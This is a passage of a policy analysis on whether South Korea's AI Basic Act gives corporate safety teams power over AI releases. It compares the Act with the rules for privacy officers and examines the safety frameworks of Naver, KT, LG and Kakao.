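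Since March 2024, that law's enforcement decree has also required companies to give the officer suitable staff and resources, access to information, and a way to report regularly and directly to the chief executive or the board. Binding rules therefore ensure that a privacy officer passes the tests on existence, independence, information and reporting. The officer's duty to correct violations might justify stopping a product in a clear case, but the law gives the officer no general veto over releases.

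Korea's network law requires the companies it covers to appoint a chief information security officer and notify the Ministry of Science and ICT. At larger companies, the officer can't hold another job. The operator guideline says there is a "direct similarity" ("직접적인 유사성") between this officer and the people who manage AI risk, but it lets companies give AI risk work to employees who have other jobs. It also says AI risk staff need to understand ethics, law and social science as well as the technology, so their job sounds harder than the security officer's, even though less of their time is protected for it.

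It is unconfirmed whether amendments during 2026 changed any of these details on privacy and security officers. A few changes of wording would not remove the contrast with the AI Basic Act.

A safety team can get some help from the privacy officer. Dari's hiring service reads applications and analyses video interviews, all of which contain personal data. If Dari's AI risk officer can't get the vendor's records, or gets no reply from the head of product, the privacy officer may be able to request much the same information under a statute. But according to the guideline, the privacy officer is mainly responsible for personal data. If Dari handles the videos lawfully and the model still marks down people who took time off to raise children, the problem may fall outside the privacy officer's job.

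Legislators could give AI risk officers the same terms by adding two or three sentences to Article 34, and companies would already know how to comply. The cost would be hard to justify for a start-up of 12 people, so legislators could copy the network law and apply the strictest terms only to companies above a certain size.

### Can duties without a veto still strengthen a safety team?

Supporters of the Act's approach can argue that a safety team doesn't need a veto if other people need its work. If Article 32 covers Norae, somebody has to write the submission to the ministry, and that person can't describe the repeat tests unless somebody has done them. If the chief executive has to approve the plan for the malware risk, they will at least learn about the risk. Similarly, for high-impact AI, a manager who signs a document that mentions biased scores can't easily tell a court two years later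 that nobody knew about them.

A veto also has problems, because a committee that can block a launch will face heavy pressure to approve it, and management can respond to a refusal by choosing different members the next year. Some safety officers may achieve more by supplying evidence that others can't ignore. The privacy officer is a reasonable example of a role that can change what a company does without a general veto.

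Every one of these duties falls on the company, which decides who carries it out. Norae could set up a compliance unit of three lawyers under the general counsel, independent of the development, business and marketing teams. The unit could bring in a few outside experts to satisfy the guideline's call for several disciplines. It would collect test results from the safety researchers, fill in the forms and file them with the ministry on time, but the people who understood the model would have no more say over the launch than before.

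Safety teams might have less influence under the Act than before. Norae's head of safety used to take bad results straight to the head of research, who sometimes listened. Now she sends them to the compliance unit, which records them as "under mitigation" and does nothing further. The head of research assumes the lawyers are dealing with them. Two of the safety team's six researchers also spend a week each quarter answering the unit's questions instead of testing.

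The filing can come after the launch, which also supports the sceptics' view. Money Today's *Can't verify safety before launch?* (2026) found in August that Korea had no system or procedure for verifying AI models before release.

The supporters' argument also depends on someone having to answer to the ministry, and few Korean firms routinely do. The filing duty comes from Article 32, and firms with high-impact AI have to send in their evidence only if the ministry asks for it.

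So the sceptics are right about releases, at least for now. The supporters have a better case on information, because even a compliance unit has to get the test results from somewhere. How much a safety team gains depends on who writes the documents and whether that person can refuse to sign, which the Act leaves to the company. Norae's head of safety has bargaining power if the lawyers need her signature to file, but otherwise she only provides material for them to attach.

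For high-impact AI, a company may be able to give a safety team's veto some legal force by writing it into its risk management plan. Article 34 requires a firm to "establish and operate" ("수립·운영") such a plan. In a non-binding notice, the ministry advises firms to follow the plan throughout the AI's lifecycle, update it periodically and record the changes. Suppose Dari's plan requires the risk officer's written approval before any update goes live. If the head of product launches one without it, Dari has a plan but isn't operating it, and the ministry could treat that as a breach of Article 34.

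This reading resembles how California enforces a developer's published framework, but it is unconfirmed whether the ministry shares it. The ministry would also have to order Dari to follow its own plan before fining it, and the fine would be small. Still, the risk officer could tell the head of product that the launch might break the law, which is a better answer than "it's our policy". Dari could remove the rule at any time, but if it followed the notice, the record of changes would show when it did so, and an investigator could compare that date with the launch date.

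## What have Korean developers changed since the Act?

The Act leaves each company in control of its own releases, so safety staff can gain power over them only through company rules. Korea's large developers have changed some of these rules since December 2024, mainly the ones that set which AI services need a safety review and how to conduct it. There is little sign that anyone has gained a new power to stop a launch, and most of the safety bodies are older than the Act.

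SPRi's *Corporate Efforts for Responsible AI and Implications* (2024) provides a baseline because it came out two months before the National Assembly passed the Act. By then Naver, LG AI Research, Kakao, KT and SK Telecom all had a committee, centre or team for AI ethics or safety. Looking at both Korean companies and foreign ones such as OpenAI, SPRi concluded that the heads of such bodies generally ranked high enough to stop or change a high-risk model. But it found that Korean companies had mostly gone no further than writing ethics guidelines.

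Most evidence of later changes comes from the companies themselves: Naver's *AI Safety Framework 2.0* (2026), LG AI Research's *LG Accountability Report on AI Ethics 2025* (2026) and KT's *Responsible AI Technical Report* (2025, revised March 2026). The evidence for Kakao comes from a news report, *Kakao Launches External Advisory Panel on AI Ethics* (Lee, 2026).

| Company | Main safety body | Written power over releases | Change linked to the Act |
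|---|---|---|---|
| Naver | AI Safety Center, founded March 2026; an earlier centre existed by June 2024 | The board makes the final decision | New safety framework, July 2026; the Act is one of three reasons given |
| LG AI Research | AI Ethics Committee, in place by October 2024 | The committee makes final decisions on ethical issues | Redesign of its impact assessment, planned for 2026; also linked to the EU AI Act |
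| KT | Responsible AI Center, founded April 2024 | KT postpones high-risk releases, but doesn't specify who decides | A method of testing AI, based partly on an analysis of the Act |
| Kakao | Technology ethics committee for the whole group, running since July 2022 | It reviews services; no stated veto | Outside advisory panel, July 2026 |
| SK Telecom | AI governance organisation, in place by October 2024 | Unconfirmed | Unconfirmed |
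| Samsung Electronics | Unconfirmed | Unconfirmed | Unconfirmed |

SK Telecom put its governance organisation under the executive in charge of external affairs. This separates it from the product teams, but an external affairs department usually knows more about regulators than about AI models.

### Naver before and after the Act

Naver is the best test case because it published safety frameworks both before and after the Act. Naver's *AI Safety Framework (ASF)* (2024) appeared in June 2024, six months before the Act passed, and the new version appeared in July 2026, more than five months after the Act took effect. Neither describes the review of a particular model, so the comparison covers only Naver's rules.

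| | June 2024 | July 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Specialist body | Future AI Center | AI Safety Center |
| Where it sits | Directly under the chief executive, according to SPRi | Under the chief responsibility officer |
| Independence | Not mentioned | The centre "maintains its independence" |
| Who takes a problem to the board | A risk management working group | Not stated |
| Final decision | The board or its risk management committee | The board, through its risk management committee |
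| Main risks | Loss of human control, and misuse | Harm to life and safety, economic harm, and unfair discrimination |
| Timing of tests | Every three months for the most capable AI, or sooner if performance rises sixfold | Before and after launch, with no fixed interval |
| Rule for the highest risk | Do not deploy | Assess the impact before launch, and keep testing afterwards |

The Act hasn't changed who can ultimately stop a launch. That is still the board, as it was in 2024. But the specialists below the board are now more independent, which is one of the five tests of formal authority. Naver now has a full-time centre outside the teams that run its services, and those teams are supposed to follow the centre's guidance.

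The new reporting line may be a step back. The head of the Future AI Center could previously go straight to the chief executive, but now reports to a chief responsibility officer. That officer may well support the centre, but could also decide that a warning doesn't need to reach the chief executive.

Naver's rule on releases has become less explicit. Its 2024 commitments were clear enough for a safety officer to quote to a product manager. Naver sorted AI systems by their purpose and their need for safeguards. It would withhold a general-purpose system that needed more safeguards until they were in place, and it would not deploy a special-purpose system, such as one for work on biochemical materials, if the need for safeguards was high. Its June 2024 announcement also promised to withhold systems until it had adequately reduced their risks.

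The 2026 framework contains no such sentence. Naver tests each service against the company's safety standards, but the framework doesn't specify what happens to a service that fails. The natural reading is that Naver holds the service back, but a product manager under pressure could read the rule as allowing a launch now and a fix later.

Suppose Naver built a tool to rank job applicants and found that it gave women lower scores. Naver's 2024 framework focused on loss of control and deliberate misuse, so it was poorly suited to such a tool, although Naver had a separate ethics consultation for its services. In 2026 the tool clearly belongs in Naver's strictest category, which covers services that could greatly affect people and are in a "special domain", defined by Naver as the areas where the Act's high-impact AI is used. Naver would assess the tool's impact before launch. This is more than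 the Act demands, because Article 35 only requires companies to make an effort to do an impact assessment.

Naver's 2024 rules explicitly covered the danger of AI helping someone make a biological weapon. They would have kept a general chatbot with that ability off the market until Naver had restricted the ability. Under the 2026 rules, the chatbot would apparently fall into the general domain, because weapons aren't on the Act's list of high-impact fields. The highest rating in that domain is "notable" risk, one level below the top. Naver would still have to put suitable safety measures in place in advance, but it wouldn't have to do the impact assessment that the hiring tool gets. By borrowing the Act's list, Naver may have improved its review of everyday services but given less prominence to the rarest and worst dangers.

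It is unclear whether Naver has dropped the 2024 rule. The copy of the old framework on its website names the AI Safety Center as the framework's manager. That centre didn't exist until March 2026, so Naver has updated the document since then, which suggests it hasn't abandoned the policy. If both frameworks apply, safety staff can still rely on the old wording. Naver could clarify this by adding one sentence to the new framework.

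The Act clearly influenced which services Naver reviews most strictly, since the framework uses the Act's own category. It is harder to judge how much the Act contributed to the creation of the AI Safety Center. The centre opened two months after the Act took effect, and the ministry's guidance recommends having an organisation to manage risk. But Naver also attributes the new framework to the spread of AI across its services and its growing use of several models in one product. *Naver Overhauls AI Safety Framework… Expands Scrutiny to Include Users and Services* (Lee, 2026) also connects the change to Naver's business strategy. A company that puts AI agents into shopping and search would probably have needed broader safety reviews even without the Act.

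### KT, LG and Kakao

KT had its main arrangements in place before the Act passed. It founded its Responsible AI Center in April 2024, and in a report that October it committed to postponing the release of any high-risk model or service until it was safe enough. The report doesn't name the person or committee that makes this decision.

KT also appointed a chief responsible AI officer in 2024. *Executive Sponsorship*, an article from the mobile operators' trade association GSMA, credits this officer with "genuine AI decision-making authority". GSMA's longer profile of KT reports that AI systems must pass a review before deployment, but describes the officer's role as coordinating and guiding the company's AI work. That role doesn't necessarily include the power to refuse a launch. GSMA was also presenting KT as an example to other operators, so it had little reason to examine whether the officer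 can overrule a product manager.

In GSMA's *Advancing Responsible AI*, the officer, Soonmin Bae, says the centre wasn't a side project or a "compliance exercise". The dates support Bae, though companies like to present their safety work as voluntary.

The Act seems to have affected KT's testing more than its organisation. According to KT's technical report, its researchers analysed the Act and foreign rules to develop a method for assessing AI. The method sorts risks into eleven categories, including violence, self-harm, privacy and weapons, and rates a model's answers from 0 (safe) to 3. Most of the categories concern harmful content, so they would help KT test a chatbot. But much of the Act's section on high-impact AI is about decisions such as who gets a job or a loan, which a system can make unfairly without producing harmful content.

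The same report lists the centre as part of KT's technology innovation group. If that group also builds KT's models, the centre lacks the separation from development that the ministry's guidance on high-impact AI recommends.

LG AI Research, which develops the EXAONE models, gives the final decision on ethical issues to its AI Ethics Committee, whose members are internal executives. An ethics committee set up under Article 28 of the Act must include at least one outsider, so LG's committee, as LG described it in February 2026, wouldn't qualify. LG doesn't have to set one up under Article 28, and its description may date from 2025. Still, the Act doesn't appear to have changed who sits on the committee.

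In 2025, LG added an AI Safety Task Force of ethics, policy, model and service specialists. LG attributes this to rapid changes in AI technology and doesn't mention the Act. The task force usefully combines people who can find problems with people who can fix them, but some members also build the models it is meant to make safer.

LG presents its ethical impact assessment, a five-stage review of each AI project, as a response to growing expectations from regulation such as the EU AI Act and the Korean Act. But LG started these assessments in 2024, and the Korean Act passed only at the end of that year. SPRi had already described a similar LG process in October. LG may have been preparing for a law it expected, or it may have added the explanation later. The redesign planned for 2026, which will match the review to the level of risk, is better evidence of the Act's influence, though LG again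 cites the EU law as well.

The assessments covered about 60 projects in 2025 and identified 219 potential risks. LG checks at the end of each project whether the team has carried out the agreed measures, and 82 per cent were complete, compared with 81 per cent in 2024. If each risk counts equally, about 40 were still open:

219 × 0.18 ≈ 39

LG explains that some projects were postponed and that other measures moved to a later phase or a follow-up project. It ranks measures from highest priority to optional but doesn't publish completion rates by rank, so the 40 measures could all be optional, or some could address serious problems in products that people now use.

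Two other LG companies have gone further in writing rules for everyday work. Since August 2025, LG Electronics has included a risk checklist in its standard development process. Staff have to identify, in the Korean Act's terms, whether a product involves high-impact or high-performance AI and whether the company is its developer or operator. They also sort the product into the EU's risk classes. This checklist is probably the most concrete sign of the Act's influence at any of these companies, because engineers have to deal with it during development.

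The telecoms company LG U+ has a review that decides whether a service is suitable to deploy or keep running, which is closer to a veto than anything in the Act. LG U+ intends its AI Ethics Committee to make the final decision, but in February 2026 the committee was only "scheduled to operate". LG U+ highlights an international certificate for AI management that it obtained in June 2025, and it doesn't attribute the new review to the Act.

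Kakao also made changes before the Act. Technology chiefs from its affiliates have met monthly since July 2022 to review the ethics and safety of the group's services. In October 2024 the company announced guidelines for managing AI risk from design to updates, according to The Asia Business Daily's *Kakao Establishes AI Risk Management System Kakao ASI... Proactive Risk Identification* (2024).

The outside panel of July 2026 is Kakao's clearest response to the Act. Its seven members come from universities, the legal profession and international organisations. Lee links the panel to the Act's enforcement and to the spread of AI agents. Kakao plans to use the panel's advice in its internal AI policy and to disclose related activities, so ignoring a strong objection may embarrass the company. There is no sign that the panel can demand test results or delay a product.

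A month earlier, the independent committee that oversees Kakao's compliance had discussed stronger AI governance at a workshop with about 30 representatives of group companies, according to *Kakao Compliance Committee Accelerates Efforts to Enhance Compliance Management* (Kim, 2026). The workshop could lead to firmer rules, but it is not itself a rule change.

### Other reasons to change

At the Seoul AI summit in May 2024, Naver and Samsung Electronics signed the Frontier AI Safety Commitments. Companies that signed promised to publish a safety framework and not to develop or deploy a model if they couldn't keep its risks below a limit set in advance. Less than four weeks later, Naver published its first framework, which included an instruction not to deploy the riskiest systems. That instruction is the most explicit rule against a release at any of these companies, and given the timing,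 it probably owes more to a voluntary promise than to the Act. The authority that Samsung's own rules give its safety staff is unconfirmed.

KT joined another voluntary agreement at the summit, the Seoul AI Business Pledge, and cites it in its October 2024 report. But KT founded its centre a month before the summit, so the pledge can't be the reason for that either.

The effects of the EU AI Act are harder to separate from those of the Korean Act because companies often prepare for both at once, as LG does. The EU began enforcing its transparency rules and its rules for general-purpose models on 2 August 2026. *EU AI법 집행 본격화…"국내 영향 제한, 대응은 필수* (이 and 남, 2026) reports that Choi Kyoungjin, the law professor who criticised the Korean Act's definitions, expected little immediate effect because Korean companies had long been thinking about these issues. 이 and 남 also say Korean industry has put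 its own compliance systems in order since January, when the Korean Act took effect. This suggests the Act has changed something, but they name no company and give no example.

Customers also give developers a reason to seek certification, since a certificate like the one LG U+ obtained can reassure a business customer that has never read the Act. LG Electronics had its AI home hub certified under an international ethics scheme, with LG AI Research as the assessor, so that certificate came from within the LG group.

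Financial companies must also fit AI into their existing internal controls, which cover biased data and unreliable models, according to *Corporate Governance 2026* (Park, Cho and colleagues, 2026). A bank that sets up an AI risk committee this year may be doing so mainly to satisfy its financial regulator.

The government's foundation model project is another possible cause. LG AI Research, SK Telecom and Naver's cloud business won places in it in August 2025, and a company competing for public support has a reason to show its model is safe. It is unconfirmed whether the project required participants to create or strengthen a safety body.

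Companies also helped to shape the law. LG Electronics reports that it contributed to the AI Basic Act, and GSMA says KT's responsible AI officer took part in discussions about it. A company's rules may therefore resemble the Act because the company copied it, or because the Act followed what large companies were already doing. A start-up with no one in those discussions would have had to adapt more.

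### Were smaller developers ready?

In Startup Alliance's December 2025 survey, almost none of the 101 start-ups felt ready for the Act. Startup Alliance supports start-ups, which would benefit from lighter rules, and how it chose the companies and worded the question is unconfirmed.

The survey's timing also limits what it can show, because the start-ups answered about a month before the Act took effect, when the ministry had not yet published its final guidance. A company that only needed to add a label to its chatbot might have felt unready because it didn't know how the label should look. It is unconfirmed whether anyone has repeated the survey since January 2026, and a second result would be needed to tell whether start-ups are now ready.

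SPRi's 2024 review includes results from a more detailed survey, which the consultancy Accenture and Stanford University ran in February and March 2024. It covered more than 1,000 organisations in 22 countries but excluded any with annual revenue below $500 million, so it doesn't cover start-ups. Respondents reported, for example, whether their company tested its models for harmful behaviour, choosing from four answers ranging from "not applied" to "fully operationalized". SPRi gives results for Asia but not for Korea. None of the listed questions covers whether safety staff can stop a release, which is the main question about their authority, so even a Korean version repeated every year would leave it unanswered.

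Smaller developers have talked more about the general burden of regulation than about what it costs them. Park Jeong-ho, an executive at the Korean company Newen AI, told ZDNet Korea in August that EU rules would inevitably mean more compliance work for companies preparing to sell abroad. Park also thought the rules could make Korean AI more trustworthy and competitive, and wanted government support for a protected setting where companies could develop and test their systems. There are no confirmed figures for how much smaller developers have spent on the Korean Act or how many people they have hired for it.

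The same task takes up a larger share of a small company's working time. If one employee at a 12-person start-up spends half her time on risk assessments, that takes about 4 per cent of the company's working hours.

### A "medium-risk" class

At the seminar in November 2026, the lawyer Kang Ji-won reported that some companies were considering managing certain services as a separate "medium-risk" group ("중위험군"), a category the Act doesn't contain. These services would fall outside the Act's definition of high-impact AI but could still harm consumers, as 김 reports. Kang didn't name the companies or say that any had adopted the idea.

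Companies might want a medium-risk class for uses such as insurance pricing, which Kang finds hard to classify. An insurer that is sure its pricing system isn't high-impact could skip the duties in Article 34. With a medium-risk class, the insurer might test the system for bias and name someone to handle complaints, without preparing everything the Act requires for high-impact AI. If the ministry later decided that the system was high-impact, much of the work would already be done.

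Naver's new framework already contains something similar. Its "notable" risk level covers general services that have many users and could seriously affect them, even in fields the Act doesn't list. LG U+ also rates its AI services as high, medium or low risk. Kang may not have had either company in mind.

A middle category could give a safety team a say over products that the law doesn't regulate, but companies could also use it for products that belong in the top category. A product manager who wants to avoid the Act's duties may find "medium" much easier to defend than "no risk", and the label makes the company look careful. The safety team should therefore decide the category, or at least be able to challenge it, and the company should record why a service isn't high-impact.

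The companies would also have to attach meaningful requirements to the medium-risk category. Requiring only a form and a signature would just add to the safety team's paperwork, while barring a launch until the team has seen the test results would give it a right to information that the Act doesn't provide.

### Who wins when people disagree?

A company's written rules can't show who prevails in a dispute. Suppose two developers have the same charter, which requires the head of safety to approve every launch. At one, the head of safety has refused twice in the past year, and the products went out months later with fixes. At the other, she has approved everything because the chief executive made it clear that a refusal would end her career.

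The opposite mistake is also possible, because KT's officer may have no written veto but enough standing that product managers never launch a product against the officer's advice. For now, that influence would protect the public as well as formal authority would.

There are hints that safety work sometimes loses out to other priorities. KT's researchers write in their technical report that companies sometimes put responsible AI behind performance or deadlines, though they are describing the field in general rather than KT specifically. One LG scientist, quoted in LG's report, valued the impact assessment but thought it could seem a burden to anyone who cared only about performance. SPRi cites 2023 research by Ali and colleagues that found similar obstacles inside technology companies, including product goals that outranked ethics, ethics teams with too little authority, and frequent reorganisations.

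LG comes closest to publishing the right kind of evidence, because it reports how many risks it found and how many measures it completed. It could add how many launches its reviewers delayed or refused, and how often an executive overruled them. One year's figures would prove little, because a company with no refusals might have excellent products or a timid safety team. Several years of figures from before and after January 2026 would make it much easier to tell whether the Act made a difference.
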